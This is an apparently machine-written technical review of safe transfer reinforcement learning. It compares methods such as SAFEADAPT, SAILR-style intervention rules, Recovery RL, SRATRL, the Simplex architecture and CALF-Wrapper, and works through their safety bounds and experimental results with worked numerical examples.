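Task 1 was the only task in which any of these guides stayed within the limit in the worst case. In task 3, the guide with a noise weight of 0.29 did worse than the one without noise. These figures come from a single batch of guides, so they can't establish which noise weight is best, but they show that training with noise doesn't reliably produce a robust policy.

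A robust guide can also teach the student nothing, because in many tasks a policy that does nothing is safe under all dynamics. Zubia and colleagues reward the guide for moving around to avoid this. They also compared the costs of students with and without a guide in the first training epoch. In task 3, with a noise weight of 0.29 and a student that doesn't randomise its actions, the guide reduced these costs by 76% on average over the tested dynamics but by only 16% in the worst case.

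### Certifying a policy while it adapts

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts from a policy that is already safe in its source task and lets it learn the target task without losing that safety. For each state in the source task, the engineer lists the actions that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then finds a range for each of the policy network's parameters such that any combination of values within the ranges gives a policy whose preferred action is safe in every source-task state. After each learning step, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

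To certify a state, the method checks the total probability of its safe actions. If $m$ safe actions have a total probability above $m/(m+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(m+1)$. All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions, the total must exceed 75%. The method calculates a lower limit on this total for the whole range of parameters by passing intervals instead of single numbers through the network.

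In a test on a small frozen lake, the holes moved between the old lake (the source) and the new one (the target). The agent reached the goal on the new lake every time, whether or not its adaptation was restricted. On the old lake, all its trajectories were safe with the restriction, compared with only 10% without it. These results are averages over ten runs, and the network received a label for the lake it was on, which made the two tasks easier to keep apart.

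The certificate covers the source task only. Going fast is safe on a dry ramp, so a certified dry-ramp policy may still go fast on the wet one. An engineer with a list of unsafe actions for the target could calculate the ranges for that task instead, but only if the starting policy were already safe there. Anisimov and colleagues also assume that the agent always takes its most likely action, so the certificate doesn't cover the other actions it sometimes takes while exploring. The certificate also requires a finite list of states and actions.

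### From a simplified model to the full robot

A source policy may come from a model that leaves out part of the robot's dynamics. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) consider a drone whose tilt determines how it moves sideways, while its position has no effect on its tilt. They train a policy in a simplified model where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full model, a separate controller turns the drone towards the commanded tilt, with some delay and error.

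If the policy stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ in the simplified model, then in the full model this probability is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $e_0$ is the tilt error at the start, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ is how much a change of command adds to the error. $D$ is an upper limit on the total change in commands over the run, and $L$ is how strongly a tilt error changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity. At each step, the two models differ by at most $L$ times the current error. Each error shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ per step, so its sum over all steps is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its initial size.

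For example, with $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $D = 0.5$, a controller with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a guarantee of 92.5%. A slower controller with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives only 72.5%. If a longer run increases $D$ to 5, the slower controller's guarantee falls below zero and becomes useless.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the policy in simulation with many controller settings and 100 starting positions for each. The drone left the safe region only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. This confirms the predicted trend but not the size of the bound. The simulated drone's equations contain no random noise, so any tilt error, however small, always leads to a different next state. The total variation is then 1, and no finite $L$ exists. The theorem fits drones with some randomness, such as gusts of wind, better than it fits this test.

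### What the engineer has to know in advance

| Work | What may differ from the source | Required knowledge | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | dynamics | largest difference in dynamics | expected return in the target |
| Vitenko and colleagues | reward | how the old rewards make up the new one; records of the relevant actions | no guarantee for long-term tasks |
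| Feng and colleagues | reward and safety score | shared features, new weights, price of safety | combined score of reward and safety |
| El Hajj Chehade and colleagues | reward and danger zones | new reward weights, location of the danger | return minus a penalty for risk |
| Zubia and colleagues | dynamics and reward | range of possible dynamics | expected safety cost in the target |
| Anisimov and colleagues | dynamics | unsafe actions in the source task | safety in the source task |
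| Rabiei and colleagues | parts missing from the model | quality of the tracking controller | probability of staying safe |

For the robot, this rules out several methods. The wet ramp has different dynamics, so methods that allow only the reward or the danger zones to change would evaluate the source policies as if the ramp were dry. Methods that allow the dynamics to change require the engineer to know how large the difference can be.

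An error in this assumption can be harmful in either direction. Suppose the engineer assumes that the chance of a fall when going slow is at most 0.05, so the worst-case value of going slow is +0.45. The robot's choice then depends on the assumed limit on the chance of a fall when going fast.

| Assumed highest chance of a fall when going fast | Worst-case value of going fast | Choice | Actual value on a dry ramp | Actual value on the wet ramp |
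|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2 | fast | +5 | −10 |
| 0.4 | −1 | slow | +1 | +1 |

With a limit of 0.2, the calculation gives a lower bound of +2, but on the wet ramp the robot gets −10. The calculation is correct, but it covers only ramps where going fast causes a fall at most one time in five, and on the wet ramp going fast always causes one. No calculation using only source data could reveal this, because none of that data comes from a wet ramp.

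With a limit of 0.4, the robot is safe on the wet ramp but gives up 4 points per trip if the ramp is dry. It would also reject source A, which is worth 4.6 on a dry ramp, and go slow for +1 instead. Zhang, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed difference is inaccurate, their method can do worse than training for the average over randomly varied tasks. They also note that a little data from the target can narrow the range. For example, the engineer could measure the ramp's friction before the first trip.

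Even a correct bound covers only the policy the engineer vetted. Once the gate and the fallback start learning, the engineer has to repeat the calculation after every update or check each action just before the robot carries it out.

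## Overruling dangerous actions during learning

AASC, the system of Zhang and colleagues, checks every action just before the agent carries it out. The gate and the learned fallback first propose an action. A *risk critic*, a learned estimate of the safety cost that follows an action, then scores the proposal. If the score is too high, a backup policy acts instead. In the Circle task, for example, the backup policy brakes until the robot stops.

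The gate can reject a source policy only after that policy has done harm, but this check can work from the first trip. That requires a backup policy that is already safe and a risk critic that is already accurate.

### Comparing an action with the backup

The risk critic's estimate $\overline{Q}(s,a)$ is the discounted probability that the agent enters an unsafe state if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the backup policy $\mu$ afterwards. AASC subtracts from this the risk of letting the backup policy act at once:

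$$\overline{A}(s,a) = \overline{Q}(s,a) - \overline{Q}(s,\mu).$$

The backup policy takes over when the difference reaches a threshold $\eta$, which is 0.08 in Circle and 0.2 in Half-Cheetah. This relative rule comes from SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

An absolute rule depends only on the risk of the proposed action. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), for example, a recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit. The table applies both rules to invented cases, with a threshold of 0.08.

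| Situation | Risk of the proposed action | Risk of the backup | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing a dry floor | 0.03 | 0.01 | allows | allows |
| Robot reaching the wet ramp | 0.12 | 0.02 | stops | stops |
| Robot already sliding down the ramp | 0.90 | 0.85 | allows | stops |

When the robot is already sliding, the backup policy would probably fail too, so overruling the learner gains little safety and prevents the robot from trying anything else. Wagener and colleagues argue that an intervention rule should not apply in such states, and that absolute rules can be too conservative there.

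The relative rule also has a weakness, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose braking now would fail with probability 0.02, and each burst of speed raises this probability by 0.07. Each increase is below the threshold of 0.08, so the backup policy never acts, and after ten bursts braking would fail with probability 0.72. The absolute rule would have stopped the first burst, because that burst raises the probability to 0.09.

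Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk under the whole system's current behavior, including the recovery policy's, so the correct estimate changes as the system learns. SAILR's critic usually estimates what happens if a fixed backup policy takes over after the action, so its target is steadier.

In their experiments, Wagener and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no cost of a violation with one that rises as the agent approaches the unsafe region, as did Zhang and colleagues. In AASC's version of Circle, the cost starts to rise 0.5 units from the boundary and reaches 0.5 at 0.25 units. The backup policy therefore acts earlier, but the critic's score is no longer a probability, so a threshold of 0.08 no longer means eight percentage points.

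### What the relative rule guarantees

Wagener and colleagues apply the performance difference lemma to the safety cost. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that results when the backup policy overrules the learner, and let $\overline{V}$ be the discounted probability of a violation from the starting states. If the critic is exact, then

$$\overline{V}^{\pi'} - \overline{V}^{\mu} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\overline{A}(s,a)\bigr]}{1-\gamma},$$

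where the average is over the states and actions that occur under $\pi'$, with later ones discounted.

Every action the rule allows has an $\overline{A}$ of at most $\eta$, and the backup policy's actions have an average $\overline{A}$ of zero. The risk of the overruled learner therefore exceeds the backup policy's risk by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With a threshold of $\eta = 0$, the robot is at least as safe as if the backup policy always acted. This guarantee holds whatever the learner proposes, even if a source policy is harmful or the gate is badly trained.

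For a critic that isn't exact, Wagener and colleagues prove the bound

$$\overline{V}^{\pi'}(d_0) \le \overline{Q}(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\eta+\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The theorem also caps $\eta+\sigma$ at $2\gamma$. Here $\sigma$ measures how far the critic's estimates fall short of being consistent, meaning that the estimate for an action is at least the cost of a violation now plus the discounted average estimate for the next state. A critic that exaggerates every risk consistently can have a $\sigma$ of 0. If the critic is correct except for errors of up to $e$ in either direction, $\sigma$ can be as large as $(1+\gamma)e$.

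Dividing by $1-\gamma$ makes these requirements very strict. The next table gives the largest increase in risk that the bound allows at a discount factor of 0.99.

| Threshold $\eta$ | Largest critic error $e$ | Allowed increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 8 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the last two rows guarantee nothing. The last row uses AASC's settings for Circle. Zhang and colleagues write that the overall relative risk is close to zero if the relative risk at each step is close to zero, but a risk of 0.08 per step isn't small over the roughly 100 steps that matter at this discount factor. AASC may well be safe in practice, because few actions come near the threshold, but experiments would have to show that.

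The guarantee also depends on how often the backup policy fails. If the policy fails on 20% of trips from the starting state, the bound starts at 0.20. But the policy has to be safe only from the robot's starting states, and it doesn't need to earn any reward, so a policy that parks the robot is good enough if the robot starts on level ground.

An engineer with several imperfect backup policies can combine them by giving each its own risk critic. For each action, the agent uses the lowest of the critics' estimates, and the combined backup takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. Wagener and colleagues prove that the combination has a $\sigma$ no larger than that of its least consistent critic. Even the robot's two dry-ramp policies could work as backups this way. Both tend to go fast, but the combined backup would go slow if the critics' estimates accounted for the wet ramp. The estimates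 wouldn't account for it if the critics had been trained only on dry ramps.

Safety has a price in reward. Suppose $P$ is the discounted probability that the rule would overrule the best policy at some point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result in its training task, then its return is at most

$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

below the best policy's. With $P = 0.05$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the learner could lose 10 units out of a possible 100. This can happen when the only profitable route goes through states that the critic considers dangerous.

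### The penalty for an overruled proposal

Overruling an action protects the robot, but it doesn't teach the learner to propose a better one.

SAILR therefore ends the learner's record of the trip when the backup policy takes over. The last entry is the action the learner proposed, with a reward of −1. The robot continues under the backup policy's control, but the learner doesn't train on those steps, so it receives the penalty and misses all later rewards.

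This makes safe proposals the best strategy, as long as the learner always has an acceptable alternative. Ordinary rewards are never negative in SAILR's analysis, so a learner that avoids interventions earns at least 0 from any point onwards, while an intervention gives a reward of −1 and ends the record. With the relative rule and a threshold of 0 or more, an acceptable action always exists, because the action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup policy. An absolute rule can reject every action in a state, and the rewards collected on the way to such a state may outweigh the penalty.

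Wagener and colleagues saw what is probably an example of this in their half-cheetah experiment. The task rewards running speed but requires one of the robot's links to stay within a range of heights. A simple rule that predicted the link's height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Policies trained with a rule that predicted several steps ahead stayed safe when that rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule failed because it left the learner no acceptable action in some states.

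The size of the penalty matters too. A learner that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result can trigger the rule with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the penalty, since every intervention costs at least that much. Its risk after the engineer removes the backup policy is therefore at most

$$\overline{V}^{\pi}(d_0) \le \overline{V}^{\pi'}(d_0) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|\tilde{R}|},$$

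where $\tilde{R}$ is the penalty. AASC uses a penalty of −2 in Circle but only −0.01 in Half-Cheetah. If the same bound applied there, a shortfall of 0.005 in return would add up to 0.0025 to the risk in Circle and up to 0.5 in Half-Cheetah. A learner trained with such a weak penalty may still need its backup policy after training.

Zhang and colleagues' description of AASC's training data also conflicts with the purpose of the penalty. They say the combined policy learns from the action the agent carried out, and the safeguard learns from the action the combined policy proposed. Suppose the combined policy proposes going fast and the backup policy brakes instead. The combined policy's training data then contains only the braking, so there is no dangerous proposal to penalise. The safeguard's training data pairs going fast with the harmless result of braking, which would teach the risk critic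 that going fast is safe.

Recovery RL does the opposite, training its task policy on proposed actions and its risk critic on executed actions. A mix-up of symbols probably explains the difference, because "task" marks the executed action in AASC's notation and the proposed action in Recovery RL's. Anyone who rebuilds AASC should follow Recovery RL here, because when Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on executed actions instead, it rarely completed its task.

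### Which part of AASC prevented the violations

Zhang and colleagues tested AASC on Circle and Half-Cheetah with five random seeds. They plot cumulative violations as curves and give no table of totals. They report that AASC had orders of magnitude fewer violations than Recovery RL and CARL, a transfer method that learns a model of possible dangers from varied source environments.

The backup policies are a more plausible explanation for the advantage than the relative rule, which the paper partly credits for avoiding an overly conservative safe region. In Circle, AASC brakes using a hand-written rule, while Recovery RL has to learn how to recover. The relative rule doesn't explain the result well because risks are never negative, so any action it stops at a threshold of 0.08 has a risk of at least 0.08. Given the same critic, an absolute rule with the same threshold would stop essentially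 all of those actions and others besides. That extra caution should reduce reward, but it shouldn't by itself cause more violations.

For an engineer with bad source policies, it matters more whether the gate or the safeguard kept AASC safe. Zhang and colleagues also gave their MULTIPOLAR baseline the safeguard, to compare the two ways of combining sources fairly. Any difference in violations between AASC and this baseline must therefore come from how they combine sources, or from chance. But CARL and Recovery RL differ from AASC in both the safeguard and the use of sources, so comparing AASC with either of them can't separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues didn't run AASC without its safeguard.

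SAILR's own experiments suggest that most of the reduction in violations came from the safeguard. Wagener and colleagues used two very similar tasks, a point robot on a circular path and a half-cheetah with a limit on the height of one link, but their agents had no source policies. SAILR still had far fewer violations during training than methods that build the constraint into the learning objective, and on the half-cheetah the difference was orders of magnitude. The result held for several versions of the risk critic, including some that relied on a deliberately inaccurate model of the robot.

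Good source policies could reduce violations further by proposing fewer dangerous actions. To measure this, an engineer would need to compare four versions of the agent, with and without sources and with and without the safeguard. With poor sources, the number of interventions would be as informative as the number of violations. If the gate learns to reject a harmful source, the backup policy should intervene less and less often.

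### When the backup policy fails

A correct warning isn't enough if the backup policy can't prevent the accident. When Thananjeyan and colleagues examined violations in Recovery RL, they found that in most tasks the recovery policy had already taken over, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't get the agent out of it. They suggest that in such tasks the system could use the warning to call a human.

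Recovery RL's backup is a learned policy, unlike AASC's braking rule. Before the main task, the engineer collects examples of violations, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The risk critic and the recovery policy train on these examples first, then keep learning during the task. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block out from among others without toppling any. Recovery RL did much worse there without the examples, but 1,000 recorded steps worked well, though the main experiments used 20,000. Stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning during the task hurt performance much less than omitting the examples.

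In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned dynamics model clearly did better than a network that learned to choose low-risk actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues think planning compensates for errors in the critic.

Each method's score was its ratio of completed tasks to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times the next best method's in simulation and 3 times the next best method's on a real surgical robot, where each method had three runs. The violation counts leave out those in the prepared examples. Such violations may do little harm in a simulator or with a person supervising, but on the wet ramp somebody would have to let the robot fall a few times to collect the examples.

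SafeExplorer, the system that Daneshmand and colleagues built around their masked gradient, also needs someone to supply a backup policy. The region in which the learner may act grows during training. Given a recovery controller, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer training falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on the Go1 robot dog, over ten seeds each. PPO is a standard learning algorithm and had no recovery controller, so these ratios include the controller's contribution.

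The ratios also exclude any falls that occurred while the recovery controller was being developed. How much this matters depends on how often the engineer reuses the controller. Suppose PPO falls 5,100 times and SafeExplorer 20 times, which gives a ratio of 255. If training the controller caused another 500 falls, the ratio for a single run is only

$$\frac{5{,}100}{20+500} \approx 9.8.$$

If the same controller protects ten training runs, the ratio is $51{,}000/(200+500) \approx 73$. A learned controller usually needs some falls during training, though a hand-designed one may need none.

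A poor controller can even cause falls. On Ant, 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. At this rate, if the robot leaves the permitted region 100 times, the controller causes or fails to prevent about 9 falls. If the learner alone would have fallen 50 times, the takeovers prevent about 41 falls, but if it would have fallen only 5 times, they add about 4. Takeovers are more likely to add falls when the permitted region is narrow, because the controller then takes over in many states where the learner was in no real danger.

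An engineer should test the backup policy on its own, starting from the states in which it will take over. Tests from the normal starting position don't show whether the policy can rescue a robot that is already tilting.

### Handing control to a policy from an earlier task

A backup policy can itself come from an earlier task. *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) trains two policies in the source environment, one to perform the task and the other only to protect the robot from events such as falls. A safety estimator, trained in the same environment, selects which policy acts when the robot moves to a new environment. Because the protective policy does not have to perform the task, it never has to sacrifice safety for reward. But the estimator may not recognise a new danger in time, just as a critic trained on dry ramps may not recognise a wet one.

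*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) introduced SaGui, which pairs a safe guide with a student. In the target task, the student at first stays close to the guide's behaviour and becomes more independent as it improves. Zubia and colleagues later trained this arrangement with noise.

SRATRL applies a similar idea to changing lanes on a motorway. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, first train a teacher on a simpler simulated road, where it earns reward only for moving. A student then learns the target task, which also rewards speed and reaching the right-hand lane. Driving too close to another car has a cost of

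$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{1.2\,v}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres and $v$ the car's speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the cost begins below 24 metres and is 0.5 at 12 metres.

When the cost of a step exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. SRATRL therefore reacts to danger after it arises, whereas a risk critic tries to predict it. Reacting can work on a motorway because the cost starts well before a collision, but it wouldn't work for a robot that shows no sign of danger until it falls.

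After each training period, the system updates the threshold by adding half the difference between a target share of teacher-controlled steps and the actual recent share. With a target of 5%, the best of the four values tested, the threshold falls by 0.05 if the teacher drove 15% of the time and rises by 0.025 if it never drove. The student thus gets more freedom as it triggers fewer takeovers. However, the update rule responds the same way whether takeovers are rare because the student drives safely or because the threshold is already too high to catch its mistakes.

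SRATRL also changes how much the student learns from the teacher's driving. It weights each teacher-controlled step by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi^S(a \mid s)}{\pi^T(a \mid s)},$$

the probability of the action under the student divided by its probability under the teacher, and keeps the result within fixed limits. If the teacher brakes with probability 0.8 and the student would have done so with probability 0.2, the step counts for a quarter of its normal weight. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the influence of mismatched samples and don't claim that it removes bias.

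The weighting gives the least weight to the steps on which teacher and student disagree most, which are often the ones from which the student has most to learn. It still helped in the experiments, where removing it raised the crash rate in medium traffic from 1% to 5%. Other parts of SRATRL may make up for the lost information, such as a penalty on actions that the teacher would rarely choose. This penalty grows when the student breaks its cost limit.

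Huang and colleagues prove that the return of teacher and student together differs from the teacher's own return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{-\log \delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the share of the disagreement between the two policies that falls in states where the teacher is in control, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\delta$ is the lowest probability the student gives to any action. Giving the teacher more control raises $\omega$ and tightens the bound.

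At SRATRL's discount factor of 0.99, the bound is too loose to use. With five actions, the most favourable $\delta$ is 0.2, which occurs when the student chooses at random. The bound is then about $17{,}900\,(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}$, while no two policies can differ by more than $100\,R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\omega$ is above 0.994, which leaves almost nothing for the student to decide. The proof also assumes that the current state determines whether the teacher or the student acts, but in SRATRL this depends on whether a costly step occurred earlier in the episode. Moreover, a return close to the teacher's offers no protection if the teacher is bad. Huang and colleagues state that they don't claim to prove that the safety constraint holds.

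The experiments give more support than the theorem does. The table shows tests in medium traffic. The Lagrangian learner starts from scratch and adjusts a penalty on its safety cost as it trains.

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Crash rate | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.26 |
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.82 |
| Lagrangian learner (PPO) | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.31 |
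| Student after SRATRL | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.80 |

The trained student crashed as rarely as its teacher while driving faster and keeping a safer distance. Takeovers alone weren't enough to achieve this, since a version with fixed takeovers but without the adaptive threshold, the weighting or the teacher-based penalty crashed in 34% to 39% of tests, depending on traffic density.

SRATRL's advantage was smaller in traffic replayed from recordings of an American highway. SRATRL crashed in 9% of tests, compared with 15% for the Lagrangian learner and 10% for a student that started from the teacher's policy and continued training. The recorded cars follow fixed paths and can't brake for the student's car, which may explain some of the extra crashes.

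The teacher in these tests was slow but rarely crashed in the target task, so the experiments show how a student can outgrow a cautious teacher. They don't test what happens when the teacher is dangerous. For example, if the robot on the wet ramp handed control to source A after its first slip, source A would go fast nine times in ten.

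## Backup controllers with proofs

The bounds for SAILR and AASC depend on the errors of a learned risk critic, and nobody can measure those errors in every state. An engineer can often prove more about a simple fixed controller, such as a rule that brakes until the robot stops. In some designs, a system that combines such a controller with an unproven policy keeps the proven property, even though the policy chooses many of the actions. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

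### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*. An unverified controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system until a monitor hands control to a verified one. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described the design as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and applied it to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

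Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call the states from which the verified controller can keep the system safe the *recoverable region*. Suppose a robot drives towards a staircase at 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$ metre to stop, so at this speed the recoverable region begins 1 metre from the edge. The monitor checks ten times a second. When the robot is 1.15 metres away, another tenth of a second without braking would bring it to 0.95 metres, too close to stop, so the monitor hands control to the verified controller, which stops the robot 0.15 metres from the edge.

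The proof works step by step. The robot starts inside the region. At each check, either the proposed command keeps it there or the verified controller takes over and does so. The robot therefore never reaches a state from which braking would come too late, whatever the unverified controller proposes.

But the proof depends on the model of the brakes. If a wet floor reduces the braking to 0.5 metres per second every second, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and the same monitor lets it go over the edge.

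Computing the region is also difficult. Maderbacher and colleagues start from a model of the system and calculate a set containing every state the verified controller could lead to. They extend the calculation in time until it produces no states outside the earlier sets, which shows that the controller stays safe indefinitely. The calculation overestimates where the system can go, so the region may be too small and the monitor may hand over control too often. Their system reduces this problem by attempting new proofs during operation for states just outside the region. They warn that many projects assume the backup controller is correct, which loses all the guarantees.

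*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also depends on the software, because the monitor and the verified controller must run in every control cycle. A crash of the operating system can therefore void the guarantee.

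### How CALF-Wrapper chooses who acts

Simplex inherits a proof by restricting where the unverified controller may take the system. CALF-Wrapper, by Malaniya and colleagues (early version May 2025), instead limits how often the unverified policy acts. CALF stands for "Critic as Lyapunov Function". A Lyapunov function is a quantity that decreases as a system approaches its goal, and control engineers use it to prove that the system gets there.

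CALF-Wrapper needs a pretrained policy, that policy's critic and a backup policy. All three stay fixed. The pretrained policy could be one of the robot's source policies, provided that it comes with a critic. The system stores a record value $v^\dagger$, which starts at the critic's value for the starting state. At each step $t$, it lets the pretrained policy act if

$$\hat v(S_t) \ge v^\dagger_t + \nu \qquad\text{or}\qquad U_t < \rho_t .$$

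Here $\hat v(S_t)$ is the critic's value for the current state, $\nu$ is a positive margin, and $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the second condition holds with probability $\rho_t$. The backup acts if neither condition holds and, by default, whenever the system is in the goal region. The record rises to $\hat v(S_t)$ when a step passes the critic test and otherwise stays the same.

Suppose the record is −100 and the margin is 0.5. A state with a value of −99.3 passes, and the record rises to −99.3. A state with a value of −99.0 then fails, because it would need at least −98.8. The pretrained policy gets control when the run has clearly improved. It also gets some turns at random, in case the critic's value estimates are too low.

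### Why the backup takes over for good

Each time a state passes the critic test, the record rises by at least the margin. If the record starts at −100 and no critic value can exceed 0, the number of passes is at most

$$\frac{0-(-100)}{0.5} = 200.$$

The random chance has to shrink fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. With $\rho_t = 0.99^t$, the expected number of random turns is at most

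$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

The pretrained policy therefore acts at most 300 times on average, even if the run never ends. Because this average is finite, with probability 1 the pretrained policy eventually stops acting and the backup controls every step after that.

A softmax gate doesn't give this result. In the earlier example, the weight of a bad source shrank only as about $1/(2t)$, so the sum of those weights grows without bound.

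Malaniya and colleagues state the property that the backup passes on as follows. From every starting state, the distance $d$ between the system and the goal region shrinks to zero with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\bigl[d(S_t) \to 0\bigr] \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

They prove (Theorem 1) that if the backup has this property and the critic's values have an upper limit, the combined system also has the property, with the same $\varepsilon$.

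The engineer can easily enforce the upper limit by capping the critic's output. If no reward is positive, no return can exceed 0, so 0 is a natural cap. The theorem doesn't require the critic to be accurate or the pretrained policy to be good.

If the backup acts alone after step $k$, the rest of the run is identical to one it would have produced by itself from the same state. The probability that the backup has taken over by step $k$ and still fails is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. As $k$ grows, the probability that the takeover has happened approaches 1, which proves that the total failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$.

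This is why the backup must succeed from every state, including any the pretrained policy might leave the system in. If the pretrained policy drives the robot down the wet ramp and the robot breaks, no backup can bring it to the goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to tasks with permanent failures unless $\varepsilon$ is large enough to allow for them. Simplex can handle such tasks because its monitor intervenes before the system reaches a state from which the backup can't recover.

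### How long the takeover can take

Theorem 1 gives no deadline, because the 200 passes may be spread over any length of time. Other theorems give deadlines, but they require a known limit on how slowly the backup approaches the goal. They also require the random chance to be zero wherever the critic's value is below its starting value, a condition the default settings don't meet.

Suppose the backup always gets close enough to the goal within 50 uninterrupted steps, from anywhere the pretrained policy can leave the system. With the numbers above, the probability of any random turn after step 1,000 is about 0.004. If there are none, the pretrained policy acts at most 1,200 times in total, which divides the backup's steps into at most 1,201 stretches. At least one stretch must then last 50 steps within the first $1{,}201 \times 50 = 60{,}050$ steps. The system therefore gets close enough to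 the goal by step 60,050 with a probability of about 0.996. This is a definite deadline, but it is 40 times as long as the longest episode in the paper's experiments.

### Results in four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested CALF-Wrapper on four tasks. A pendulum has to stand upright, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, and an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface, preferably without crossing a contaminated zone. In the fourth task, a mobile robot can collect a moving treasure before it drives to its goal. The backups are simple controllers, and those for the underwater vehicle and the robot steer straight for the goal, ignoring the zone and the treasure.

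For each task, the researchers saved a weak, a medium and a strong version of the pretrained policy from one training run, each with its critic. They also varied the random chance so that it averaged between 0% and 95% over an episode. They recommend the 10% setting, which for 1,000-step episodes is almost exactly the $0.99^t$ in the example. The table shows the average return at this setting over 100 trials.

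| Task | Backup alone | With weak policy | With middling policy | With strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −376 | −258 | −203 |
| Cart and pole | −763 | −614 | −464 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −1,293 | −498 |
| Treasure robot | −30 | −116 | −8 | +33 |

The system reached the goal in every trial summarized in this table, as did the backups alone. The strong policies alone reached it in 77% of trials on the pendulum and 92% on the cart. On the pendulum and the underwater vehicle, combining the backup with the strong policy earned significantly more than using either alone. These comparisons vary the starting position but use only one trained policy per task, so another training run could give different results.

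The underwater vehicle also shows that an agent can suffer severe negative transfer while its proven property still holds. With the weak policy, the vehicle reached the opening every time, but its return was almost three times as far below zero as the backup's.

When the weak policy got more random turns, the system often failed to reach the goal before the episode ended.

| Average random chance | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Underwater vehicle | Treasure robot |
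|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 35% | 99% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| 50% | 72% | 96% | 45% | 97% |
| 70% | 12% | 77% | 18% | 17% |

These failures don't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns what happens eventually. At the 70% setting in a 1,000-step episode, the random chance adds up to about 1,300 expected turns over unlimited time, so the test ends long before the backup has taken over.

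A strong policy doesn't always prevent this. With its strong policy, the treasure robot reached the goal in all trials at the 35% setting but in only 6% of trials at the 70% setting. Its average return barely changed, from 34.3 to 34.0.

The recommended margins, about 0.016 to 0.05, are also much smaller than the 0.5 in the example. With a starting value of −100 and a margin of 0.05, the critic test could pass up to 2,000 times, which is more than the 200 to 1,500 steps in an episode. The limit in the proof therefore can't explain why the backup gained control so soon. In practice, the test passed far less often than the limit allows. With no random turns, the backup supplied 70% to 99.5% of the actions.

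To test the effect of critic errors, the researchers used the strong policies without random turns and added random noise to the critic's values before applying the cap. The system reached the goal in every trial, with noise whose standard deviation was 2, 20 or 200 times the margin. Returns fell clearly in only two tasks, and only at the highest noise level. The underwater vehicle's return dropped from −560 to −658 and the treasure robot's from 23 to −22, both close to what their backups earn alone.

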